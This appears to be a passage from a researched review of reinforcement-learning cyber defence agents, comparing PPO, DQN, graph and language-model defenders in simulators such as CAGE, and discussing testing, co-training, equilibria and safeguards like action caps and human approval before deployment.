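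| PPO, with a summary of the whole network | 0.817 | 0.563 | 0.996 |
| DQN, an earlier design | 0.738 | −0.039 | −0.030 |

The policy in the first row takes the graph as input but puts the results into a fixed list, so it loses the guarantee above. The policy in the third row adds a summary of the whole network to each machine's description, because two layers of averaging carry information across only two connections.

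The DQN did well on small networks and failed on larger ones, although its training scores were comparable. King and colleagues suggest that PPO explores better. They also suggest that the earlier design may be at fault, because it adds up the machines' descriptions, and the total can change with how densely a network is connected. The experiment changed the algorithm and the design together, so it can't show that graph policies need PPO.

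In CAGE 2, renumbering every machine changed the scores of the second and third designs by less than 2%. The fixed-position policy's total score fell to −1,951, barely better than the −1,999 for random actions. This robustness came with a lower score on the original network, where the best renumberable policy scored −60.14 in total and CardiffUni scored −54.57. Both renumberable policies also did poorly when the researchers added eight user machines, which gave the attacker many more places to hide.

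### Sets of machines and shorter menus

An entity-based policy treats the network as a set of machines and learns which of them are relevant to one another. In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. They trained it in Yawning Titan on a new random computer network in every episode and tested it on 1,000 random networks of each size. The reward is the percentage of machines that stay clean, averaged over the episode.

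| Trained on | Tested on 10 machines | Tested on 20 | Tested on 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 machines | 93.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
| 20 machines | 93.8 | 96.2 | 95.5 |
| 40 machines | 92.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |

An ordinary PPO policy struggled to learn at all when the network changed every episode. The transformer's scores barely depend on the size of the network it trained on, except for a drop from 97.6 to 95.5 when tested on 40 machines. That drop is larger than it looks, because 97.6 means about one compromised machine at a time and 95.5 means nearly two. The policy trained on 40 machines also had a rare collapse that doesn't show in the averages, scoring only 16.1 in its worst episode on 10 machines.

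All these tests used the same attacker, which picks its targets at random, and the policy could see exactly which machines the attacker had compromised. The results are therefore good evidence about new networks but not about new attacks.

TERLA, the system in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, also shortens the list of actions. Its PPO agent compresses the network graph into 70 numbers and chooses one of five options: do nothing, check the least compromised machine for malware, or take the most compromised machine and remove its malware, rebuild it or place a decoy on it. A fixed rule then picks the machine by counting the alerts on each one.

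In CAGE 4, separate TERLA agents for each part of the network scored an average of −2,773 per episode, about the same as −2,825 for ordinary PPO agents. A single TERLA policy used in every part did better, at −2,048. TERLA agents took an action on only 6–7% of steps, compared with about a third for ordinary PPO, so they would disturb users less. But the single policy had trained in all the parts it defended, against the same kind of attacker, so the result shows that one policy can defend several networks, but not that it could defend an unfamiliar one.

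The targeting rule would probably fail against an attack that raises no alerts. It would count the infected machine among the least compromised, and only the malware check could reach it.

A short list of actions should help a DQN by reducing overestimation. In the simplified case of equally good actions, the highest of five estimates is about 1.2 standard deviations too high, compared with 2.6 for CAGE 2's 145 actions. Nobody seems to have tried TERLA with DQN, but an attention-based design similar to the transformer has worked with DQN. According to Symes Thompson and colleagues, an earlier defender for industrial control networks by Mern and colleagues used a version of deep Q-learning to estimate the value of every action on every machine.

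### Graph policies against new attackers

The guarantee about renumbering applies when the same descriptions appear in a different order. A new attack changes the descriptions, so a graph policy's response has to be tested by experiment, and the results conflict.

King and colleagues' graph policy did well against slowed attackers. Its penalty against the slow B-line halved, as it should against an attacker that does half as much, and its score against the slow Meander stayed about the same or improved slightly. But they ran this test with the fixed-position policy, which collapsed when they renumbered the machines, so they showed robustness to slower attackers and robustness to renumbering with different policies. When they trained graph policies against one CAGE 2 attacker and tested them against the other, the policies did only about as well as a hierarchical PPO agent without graphs.

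Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, report better results. Their agent, also trained with PPO, compresses a graph of the network into a short list of numbers. It then uses optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions with the least total movement, to spread these lists over a space with no gaps. This is meant to place unfamiliar networks close to familiar ones. They built three variants, and the table compares the variants' cross-test scores with the closest available scores on familiar attackers. The ± figures are standard deviations.

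| Variant | Trained against | Tested against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Meander | B-line (new) | −15.93 ± 5.24 |
| Second | B-line | Meander (new) | −20.76 ± 14.52 |
| Third | Both | B-line (familiar) | −41.78 ± 20.17 |
| Third | Both | Meander (familiar) | −20.49 ± 10.48 |

The agent scored much better against B-line when it had never trained against it, probably because the rows come from different variants with different training and so aren't comparable. Without the second variant's scores against the attacker it trained on, nobody can calculate how much its performance fell against an unfamiliar one.

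The cross-test scores are still impressive in absolute terms. In an earlier study, PPO defenders that read the network as a list scored −145 or worse against Meander after training only against B-line. The graph agent averaged −20.76 after the same change of attacker. However, scores can't rise above zero, so its standard deviation of 14.52 implies that some episodes were much worse than the average. Like every test that swaps B-line and Meander, this one gave the attacker a new path but used techniques the agent had already faced in training.

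Ramamurthy and Dhir say that their graph agent needs 3–10 times as much training as other leading agents to match them. On the original network, it scored −41.78 against B-line, about three times the penalty of CardiffUni's PPO policy (−13.23). When the researchers shuffled the machines, the graph agent's score stayed the same and CardiffUni's fell to −699. In another test, they switched the first variant to a different network halfway through each episode. Its penalty per step rose from 0.71 to 1.31 by step 75, while ordinary PPO's rose from 0.47 to 2.78. The replacement was one of the eight networks used to train the agent, so the test covered only switching between familiar networks.

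KEEP provides the clearest test of new attack techniques. It is a PPO defender from King's group that uses the same kind of graph network with a global summary. Before retraining, it failed against stealthy exploits, which shows that a graph can't make up for missing alerts.

### Training against a learning attacker

Designers can train an attacker to look for the defender's weaknesses, which a scripted attacker never does. The defender can either stay fixed during this training or learn at the same time. Hicks and colleagues recommend the second approach, called co-evolution or co-training, because defenders trained against fixed attackers can be brittle.

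Potteiger and colleagues used the simpler version with KEEP, training an attacker first and then retraining the defender against it, both with PPO. Against KEEP, an attacker with the stealthy exploit and the standard CAGE 2 reward disrupted the operational server on 14% of steps. With a reward for each stage of progress through the network, it disrupted the server on 71–73% of steps. A designer who had tried only the standard reward would have underestimated how vulnerable KEEP was to a better-trained attacker.

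The better reward required an expert to write the stages of the attack, such as flooding at least three machines and then breaking into an enterprise server. The attacker learned to carry out that plan, and the defender learned to stop it. Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained defender against the attacker it had trained with and the two scripted attackers. With both new techniques, its score against the trained attacker improved from −894 to −40, but nobody knows how it would do against an attacker following a different plan.

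An attacker also has no reason to learn more than it needs to beat the current defender. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) trained both sides with PPO in a grid game where an attacker sends units towards a team of four defenders. After 500 episodes, the attacker used two tactics almost constantly, hiding a damaging unit behind a tough one in 98% of episodes and attacking on both flanks in 94%. The defenders responded by learning to concentrate their fire and spread out.

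The defenders spread out in 93% of episodes after co-training, compared with only 13% after training against a random attacker. They learned more from a capable opponent, but Hill did not test the co-trained defenders against attackers with other tactics, so they may have learned to counter little beyond two tactics.

### Why co-training can go round in circles

Suppose a network has two servers, and the attacker and defender each pick one at the same time. Losing server A subtracts 3 points from the defender's score, and losing server B subtracts 1.

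| | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender protects A | 0 | 1 |
| Defender protects B | 3 | 0 |

If the defender protects A, the attacker learns to attack B. When the defender then learns to protect B, the attacker switches back to A, and the cycle repeats. After each round of training, the defender stops the latest attacker completely, so a designer who tests only against that attacker would record a perfect score every time, even though the defender had made no lasting progress.

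The defender's best strategy is to protect A 75% of the time, at random. The defender then loses an average of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 points if the attacker chooses A and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 if the attacker chooses B, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. The attacker's best strategy is to attack B 75% of the time. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

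This is particularly hard for a DQN because it doesn't randomise once exploration is off. A fixed choice loses at least 1 point against an attacker who knows it. PPO can learn the 75% directly because its policy consists of probabilities, although training can still oscillate around the right value. The DQN's replay buffer makes this harder because it contains steps played against attackers who have since changed their behaviour.

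### Keeping old opponents

Designers can stop the cycle by keeping every policy they train. The double-oracle method starts with a small pool of policies for each side and repeats three steps, which *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) sets out:

1. Find the equilibrium between the two current pools, as a percentage for each policy.
2. Train a new attacker against the defenders' mixture, and a new defender against the attackers' mixture.
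3. Add each new policy to its pool, unless the pool already contains it.

In the two-server game, the pools soon contain both choices for each side, and the first step then gives the 75% mixture. The defender no longer forgets how to protect server A while learning to protect server B.

The method works with DQN. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019) used deep Q-learning to train new policies for both an attacker and a defender that keeps changing its machines' configuration. Each DQN always makes the same choice in a given state, but the defender can pick one from the pool at random at the start of each episode, so an attacker can't predict which it will face.

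Reaching an equilibrium is guaranteed only if each new policy is the best possible response to the other side's mixture of policies. On a realistic network, no algorithm is certain to find that response, so *A Scalable Approach* uses whatever policy training produces. *CyGym* (2025) adds that the search becomes much harder when an action can apply to any subset of the machines; ten machines have 1,024 subsets.

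According to *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026), most of the computation happens before the equilibrium is calculated, because the program must first play every defender against every attacker enough times to average out luck. Two pools of 20 policies require 400 pairings, and adding one policy to each requires 41 more. If every estimated score is within τ of the true one, neither side can gain more than 2τ by leaving the calculated equilibrium, because the estimates can be off by τ for its old strategy and by τ for its new one.

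DQN researchers are still working on such contests. Potteiger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Makarem and colleagues that trains attackers and defenders together with Q-learning and DQN. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) sets human players and two kinds of DQN defender against a DQN attacker in a game much like the one above. The human sessions use a graph of six vulnerabilities. The attacker takes a node only if it picks that node and the defender doesn't. *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (2025) belongs to a line of work on Nash Q-learning, where the update target uses the value of the equilibrium instead of the highest next value. In the two-server game, the equilibrium value is −0.75.

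A simulated attacker can only combine the actions its designer has provided. Co-training can therefore produce new strategies, but someone still has to add each new technique to the simulator. Masukawa and colleagues' language-model attacker beat five frozen PPO defenders, and they propose using such attackers to train stronger defenders.

### Measuring uncertainty

A DQN could also learn to detect when its estimates are unreliable. The usual method is to train several copies of the network and measure how much their estimates differ. Suppose five copies value isolating a server at −1, −3, −4, −5 and −12, and restoring it at between −5.3 and −5.7. An ordinary DQN would isolate the server because isolation has the better average, −5 compared with −5.5. A more cautious DQN might subtract a standard deviation from each average, which gives about −8.7 for isolation and −5.6 for restoring, and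 would restore the server.

During training, the designer can add the standard deviation instead of subtracting it, so that the agent tries the actions whose values are most uncertain, much as Jiang and colleagues' agent did on its grid.

The most relevant recent work, *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), trains an electricity grid controller that chooses actions directly, together with a value network that estimates the full range of possible returns. The method produces several estimates, either from separate copies of the network or by randomly switching off parts of one, and divides their total variation into uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from lack of data. Uncertainty from lack of data should be higher in conditions absent from training, including attacks on the grid, and it also encourages exploration during training. A DQN could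 use the same kind of value network.

Apparently no one has published a test of this method on a DQN that chooses responses to a withheld network attack. It would probably fail in some important cases. If an attack sets off no alert, all the copies receive the same observation they would from a quiet network, and their outputs agree as if nothing were wrong. Their outputs would also agree in the example of the decoy on the wrong server, where the alert was the same as in training and only the attacker's next move had changed.

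### Learning to adapt quickly

Meta-learning accepts that the defender will need retraining and tries to make it fast. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) describes the best-known version, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which has two loops. The inner loop starts from shared weights θ and adapts them to one attack, *i*. The outer loop then adjusts the shared weights so that the adapted versions do well:

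$$\theta_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla \sum_i L_i(\theta_i)$$

Here *L_i* is the loss on attack *i*, ∇ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α and β set the step sizes. MAML trains weights to improve quickly after a little experience of a new attack. They may perform worse at first than weights from ordinary training on varied attackers, which optimises for immediate performance.

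MAML's formula works with a DQN's loss as well as PPO's, but in network security it has mostly been tested on attack agents. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* explores MAML-based attack agents and cites an earlier system that uses MAML for automated penetration testing, in which a program probes a network for weaknesses.

The problem is harder for defenders because meta-learning's inner loop needs experience of the new attack and a reward that scores it correctly. At the Raspberry Pi's two minutes a step, an episode of 100 steps would take more than three hours, whereas the PaperCut attackers took over a school's network in seven minutes. If the reward came from an anomaly detector that missed the intrusion, meta-learning would also make the agent adapt faster in the wrong direction.

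## How should an agent be tested and limited before it acts on a live network?

In November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no defender in production that had learned its response policy by reinforcement learning. Oesch and colleagues had reported the same in 2024. Automated response in production still runs on playbooks. An organisation can check a playbook by reading it, but it can judge a learned policy only by testing it.

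### Unrealistic simulations and badly framed tasks

Hicks and colleagues, in guidance from the Alan Turing Institute's workshop, distinguish two reasons why a defender that succeeds in a simulator may fail on a real network. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between the simulated machines, users and attackers and the real ones. The *modelling gap* comes from how the designer represents the network as observations, actions, time steps and rewards.

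If nobody prints anything in a simulation of the school's network, the agent can isolate the print server without disturbing anyone, and it will probably do so too readily at the real school. This is a virtualisation gap, and simulated users would help to close it. Even if the simulation copies the network exactly, an agent that observes only one bit per machine, for "alert" or "no alert", can't distinguish a maintenance tool from an intruder who is reading passwords. This is a modelling gap, and it would remain even if the agent trained on the school's own machines.

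Hicks and colleagues advise designers to start with the smallest version of the problem that still includes the real decision. Designers should then check early that real software produces similar alerts and that each action has the effect the simulator assumes. Timing needs particular care, because a simulator usually treats every action as one step, while rebuilding a real server takes minutes, during which the attacker keeps working.

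### Attackers, training runs and measures

It makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest resources, which use attackers withheld from training and tuning. Hicks and colleagues accept fixed attackers for debugging, but want later ones to act partly at random, change strategy or adapt to the defender. A defender may cope with one kind of novelty and fail on another, so the withheld attackers should include one that uses familiar steps in a new order, one that uses a new technique, and one trained against the finished policy.

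Every comparison should also include a defender that does nothing. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) at first credited their defenders with stopping an attacker that had malfunctioned. They found the fault only by comparing their defenders with one that did nothing. After that, they started each day with an undefended attack to confirm that the attacker worked.

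The designer should then repeat the training several times, because a single good defender is weak evidence that the training method is reliable. Rice and colleagues repaired two faults in the training program of KEEP, the graph-based PPO defender, and retrained it for CAGE 4 from three random starting points. The three versions' average scores ranged from −317 to −190, and only one matched the released version's average of −191.

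A finished policy's test scores also depend on chance, because PPO defenders usually draw their actions at random. Rice and colleagues found that an average over 100 episodes had a standard error of about 6.3 points, and that two identical copies of KEEP could differ by 14.9 points. The top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart, so it would take roughly 1,500 episodes per defender to separate them with reasonable confidence. A DQN with exploration switched off doesn't add this noise, but its scores still vary with the attackers, the users and its training.

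An organisation that trains several defenders and picks the one with the highest score should test that defender again on new episodes. When scores are noisy, the highest one overestimates the defender's true performance on average, for the same reason that the highest of several noisy Q-values overestimates the true value.

The results should include measures that don't depend on the reward, such as the ground-truth score and the average of the worst 5% of cases. Hicks and colleagues also recommend recording which machines the attacker reaches, how it reaches them, and where the defender acts. One such measure is rarely enough. In CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues compared KEEP with a handwritten rule. By KEEP's own criterion, 65.2% of the rule's Restore orders were correct, compared with 45.6% of KEEP's, and the rule also recovered more machines. Yet the rule scored 333 points worse, almost entirely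 because CAGE 4 deducts a point for every Restore order, even those discarded because the agent is busy. When the researchers held each order until the agent was free, the scores were too close to tell which was better.

### Adding users and real software

In one of the most realistic tests so far, Nyberg and colleagues trained PPO defenders in the MAL Simulator and moved them, without retraining, to a network of 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An automated attacker then had two hours to break in. Every 30 seconds, the defender read the latest alerts and could shut down a machine, block its traffic to other subnets, or wait.

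Simulated staff exchanged emails, opened files and used remote desktops. Their activity raised the false alert rate for each possible attack step from 1.7% to 3.3% per time step. The table shows costs with these users present. Attack costs come from compromised machines and defence costs from machines the defender disabled, both weighted by the machines' importance. The direct attacker took the fastest route to the payroll server, while the exploring attacker chose its targets more randomly.

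| Defender | Exploring attacker: attack cost | Defence cost | Direct attacker: attack cost | Defence cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 1,479 | 8,046 |
| PPO | 1,815 | 12,456 | 1,435 | 11,770 |
| PPO trained with noisy alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | 1,655 | 4,157 |
| Human operators | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,141 | 815 |

The PPO defender trained with noisy alerts had a lower total cost than the fixed rule against both attackers, but against the direct attacker its total was twice that of doing nothing. Damage from an attack would have to count for about 3.4 times as much before using this defender was better than doing nothing. In a test without simulated users, the figure would be only 1.25, which would have made the defender look nearly ready.

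The human operators did far better than any program against the exploring attacker, mainly because they seldom acted on false alerts. But only five people took part, so their exact scores are uncertain.

Training with only 1% false alerts and 1% missed alerts more than halved the defence cost. A rate closer to the test network's 3.3% might have helped more. Oesch and colleagues likewise warn that an agent may fail in a real environment if the detection rates in training don't match those in operation.

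The move also exposed faults that would not have shown up in a simulator. In an early version, blocking a machine's traffic also blocked its alerts, so the defender received no further information about that machine. Some orders never ran because a queue was full, but the agent continued as if they had. Simulated users turned machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability. An action that deleted a compromised account also broke the machine, because the attacker usually took over the administrator's account.

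There is less evidence on deep Q-learning. Nyberg and colleagues describe earlier work by Iturbe and others, who trained DQN and PPO defenders directly on a network of virtual machines. That network had only four hosts and no simulated users, and the training took a long time.

### Transfers in the UK programme

The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, funded by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, developed a series of increasingly realistic environments, from Yawning Titan through PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, which runs on virtual machines and physical hardware. One aim was to train an agent in PrimAITE and then move it to PalisAIDE. Hicks and colleagues report that the programme had some success, but that significant engineering effort was needed to handle differences between the simulator and the real system.

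In another project, the programme moved an agent called VIRA onto a physical test bed of sensors, a robot, servers and laptops. VIRA uses reinforcement learning to contain attacks on equipment that has no security expert nearby. Its designers translated alerts from different systems into one fixed set of categories, so the agent received the same kind of input in training and on the test bed. In a live trial, VIRA blocked only the connection used in a password-guessing attack, but applied a broader block when a machine that had already shown signs of compromise began scanning the network. The team judged the responses comparable to a human defender's.

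The VIRA trial shows that the whole chain from alert to action can work on real equipment, but it doesn't show how often it would. By 2024, the programme's trained agents had successfully defended networks of up to about 20 machines. The programme's deep Q-learning project, which protects a convoy of military vehicles, had outperformed randomly acting agents in simulated attacks.

Policies have also lost performance in other transfers. *FOE-Dreamer* cites success rates as low as 66% when policies move from simulation to emulation, a test network that runs real software. It therefore uses experience collected from an emulated network to train a model of that network, then does most of its policy training inside the model. This avoids the move from a hand-built simulator, but the emulated network still has no real attackers or users.

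The last test before deployment is on part of a working network. DARPA's CASTLE programme planned this step after simulation and emulation. An organisation could begin by letting the agent recommend responses without carrying them out. Analysts would quickly see how often it recommended disconnecting a healthy machine, but they wouldn't learn what effect an untried response would have had.

### Reversible steps, caps and approval

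Even a well-tested agent will make mistakes, so designers also need to limit the harm that one mistake can do. The most basic limit is a list of permitted actions that a separate program enforces. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, gave such a list to defenders based on language models. A checking program rejected any output that was badly formatted or requested an unlisted action. The defenders contained 13 of 18 simulated attacks modelled on a ransomware group's methods. In four others, the checker rejected the defenders' output, so a strict check can also block a defence. A DQN can't produce badly formatted output because it only chooses from a fixed set of actions.

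The agent should start with actions that it can easily undo. In Nyberg and colleagues' test, the defender could not turn a machine back on or lift a block, so it was penalized for a false alarm at every step until the episode ended. For a machine whose availability they rated 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, the penalty was 4 per step for a shutdown and 2 for a block. A false alarm at the start of the two-hour, 240-step episode would therefore bring a total penalty of 960 for a shutdown or 480 for a block, but only 40 if the block expired after ten minutes. If the alert was genuine, expiry would let the attacker back in, so the agent should check the machine again before lifting the block.

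A cap on how many flows the agent can block limits the damage from wrong blocks but doesn't make the agent more accurate. In the earlier example of a network with a million flows a day, the detector raised 10,966 alarms, of which 976 were genuine. Blocking on every alarm would cut off 9,990 legitimate flows. If the agent could block only 100 flows a day and chose among the alarms at random, it would cut off about 91 legitimate flows but stop only about nine attacks. An attacker could also use up the day's blocks by setting off harmless alarms first. The agent should therefore save its blocks for the alarms where a missed attack would do the most harm.

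A designer can cap the number of blocks a DQN agent makes by masking its blocking actions once it reaches the limit. The agent then takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value, which may be a poor choice if it wasn't trained with the cap. It should therefore train with the cap, and its observation should include how many blocks remain.

Disruptive steps, such as isolating a domain controller, should wait for a person's approval. But the school in the PaperCut attack had about six minutes to act after the first alert, and an analyst might take ten to answer. So the agent needs permission to take a less disruptive step while it waits, such as briefly blocking the print server's connections to the rest of the network.

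The system must also carry out the person's order at the right moment. Rice and colleagues tested a scripted supervisor that could overrule two CAGE 4 defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. The simulator discarded orders that arrived while an agent was busy. Holding them until the agent was free improved KEEP's score by 25 points per episode and H-MARL Expert's by 28. Against a more destructive attacker, the gains were 173 and 316 points. If a DQN is to learn from such interventions, its replay buffer must record the action that ran, rather than the one the agent proposed or the person ordered.

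### When a fallback helps

A designer can also have the agent switch from the learned policy to fixed rules when the input looks unfamiliar. The monitor that Samaddar and colleagues built for CAGE 2 could trigger this switch.

However, the rules won't necessarily do better on unfamiliar input. Two PPO defenders trained only against B-line were tested against Meander. One still beat the rule of always using Restore and the other did not, so switching to that rule would have helped only the second. Unnecessary switches also hurt performance, since a good learned policy does far better than the rule against attackers it trained against. Designers should therefore test the fallback rules against the withheld attackers as well.

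A more serious problem arises when the fallback relies on the same detector as the agent, because neither will respond to an attack that the detector misses. If each stealthy exploit had a 10% chance of detection, as in KEEP's tests, and detections were independent, an attacker who needed five exploits would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of going undetected. A fallback triggered by the alarms of Zaro's autoencoder would also seldom have started during an attack.

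A sensor can also be missing. In Nyberg and colleagues' network, the machine where the attacker started was supposed to send alerts, but by mistake it had no monitoring software throughout the evaluation. No threshold on the other machines' alerts could have revealed what happened there.

Designers can reduce this risk by basing the fallback on different evidence, such as attempts to log in with decoy passwords that no legitimate user would enter. They can also run some defences on a schedule instead of waiting for an alarm. Rebuilding a machine every week would remove an unnoticed intruder from it after three and a half days on average, although an intruder with stolen passwords might return.

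### Changing priorities without retraining

Operators may also need to change what the agent protects during an attack. A hospital might normally put availability first, then decide that keeping patient records confidential matters more once an intruder approaches the database. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, developed a way to do this without retraining. They combine a trained PPO policy with a second policy that favours one priority:

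$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}$$

α is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator can change at any time. The second policy scores each action by how well it protects the relevant servers, and gives actions a higher probability the closer their scores are to the best possible score. Confidentiality covers the authentication and database servers, integrity covers the authentication and web servers, and availability covers all three.

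Suppose the PPO policy assigns a 1% probability to restoring the database server, and the second policy assigns 60%. With α at 0.5, the combined probability is 30.5%. In an adaptive version, α is 1 whenever the agent observes that an attack has affected one of the relevant servers, and 0 otherwise.

Mujtaba and colleagues tested this on versions of the CAGE 2 network with 16, 31, 46 and 61 machines. They trained new PPO defenders for each size, so the tests don't show whether a defender trained on one size would work on another. The ordinary reward didn't account for the three kinds of server, and the unadjusted defenders never learned to protect them. As an alternative, the researchers retrained the defenders with a bonus for protecting those servers.

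The table shows results for the availability priority against an attacker that targets those servers. "Damage" is a weighted measure of harm to all three priorities, and lower is better. The reward covers the rest of the network, and its best possible value is 0. Episodes were longer on the larger network, so rewards are comparable only within a column.

| Defender | Damage, 16 machines | Reward, 16 machines | Damage, 46 machines | Reward, 46 machines |
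|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0.61 | −3,199 | 0.56 | −8,343 |
| PPO, unadjusted | 0.61 | −588 | 0.59 | −2,102 |
| Fixed mixture, α = 0.5 | 0.15 | −1,947 | 0.14 | −11,627 |
| Second policy alone, α = 1 | 0.09 | −5,492 | 0.08 | −29,726 |
| Adaptive | 0.08 | −1,842 | 0.08 | −11,206 |
| PPO, retrained with largest bonus | 0.01 | −1,146 | 0.48 | −2,974 |

On the small network, retraining the defender led to less damage and a higher reward than any of the adjustments. On a network of 46 machines, the retrained defender no longer protected the servers well, while the adjusted ones still did. But the adaptive defender earned a worse reward than a defender that only monitored, so protecting the chosen servers had left the rest of the network worse off.

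Mujtaba and colleagues describe the trade-off between protection and reward as independent of scale. The confidentiality results fit that description, since the adaptive defender's penalty was about 1.6 times the unadjusted defender's on both networks. For availability, however, the ratio rose from 3.1 on 16 machines to 5.3 on 46. An operator would need to know the penalty for each priority on their own network before changing α.

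The adaptive version performs about as well as the unadjusted policy when the attacker leaves the chosen servers alone. On 16 machines, it scored −724 against such an attacker, compared with −729 for the unadjusted policy and −817 for the fixed mixture. However, it reacts only after a server is harmed, and by then the data may be gone. If the detector misses the harm, α stays at 0. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest raising α at early signs of an intrusion instead.

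They say the method also works with off-policy agents, but they tested it only with PPO here. A DQN outputs values instead of probabilities, so a designer would first have to convert the values into probabilities.

### Language models on the same test

A language model doesn't need to train on each network, and it can explain its choices in words. In an early comparison, *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested a team of GPT-4o-mini agents and a team based on KEEP, trained with PPO, against the same CAGE 4 attackers. The KEEP team did better, averaging −493 to the language models' −2,547. The language models also took about 100 times as long to run and sometimes misread messages from other agents. Even so, they needed less than ten seconds per step, far less time than it takes to rebuild a server.

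The test favoured PPO because the language models' instructions omitted the reward and the option to do nothing. Each setting also ran for only two episodes, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even at the time.

*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) reports that a specially trained language model performed about as well as PPO on an attack from CAGE 2 and another simulated intrusion, and wasted fewer actions in CAGE 2. PPO needed 10 to 20 minutes of training for each incident, longer than the whole intrusion at the school lasted.

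By October 2026, large language models had overtaken reinforcement learning, at least in one simulator. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested both on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines. A planner picked a subnet to protect for five steps, and at each step an executor placed a decoy, isolated a machine or did nothing. The planner and the executor could each be a PPO policy or a language model with no training for the task.

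When Llama-3.3-70B chose both the subnet and the response, the attacker moved to another machine on only about 1% of steps and almost never disrupted its target. This held for all three network sizes, whereas the PPO defenders needed retraining for each. Using a language model only to choose the subnet helped much less, so the choice of response seems to matter more. Smaller models became unreliable as the network grew, as did some models trained specifically for cybersecurity.

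The attack followed a script built from a public catalogue of techniques, which the language models' training data probably described, so success against it is weak evidence that the models can stop techniques nobody has described yet. To test that ability, researchers would have to keep an attack out of a language model's training data, which is much harder than keeping one out of a simulator. The learned defenders in all three comparisons used PPO, and nobody seems to have compared a DQN with a language model on the same test.
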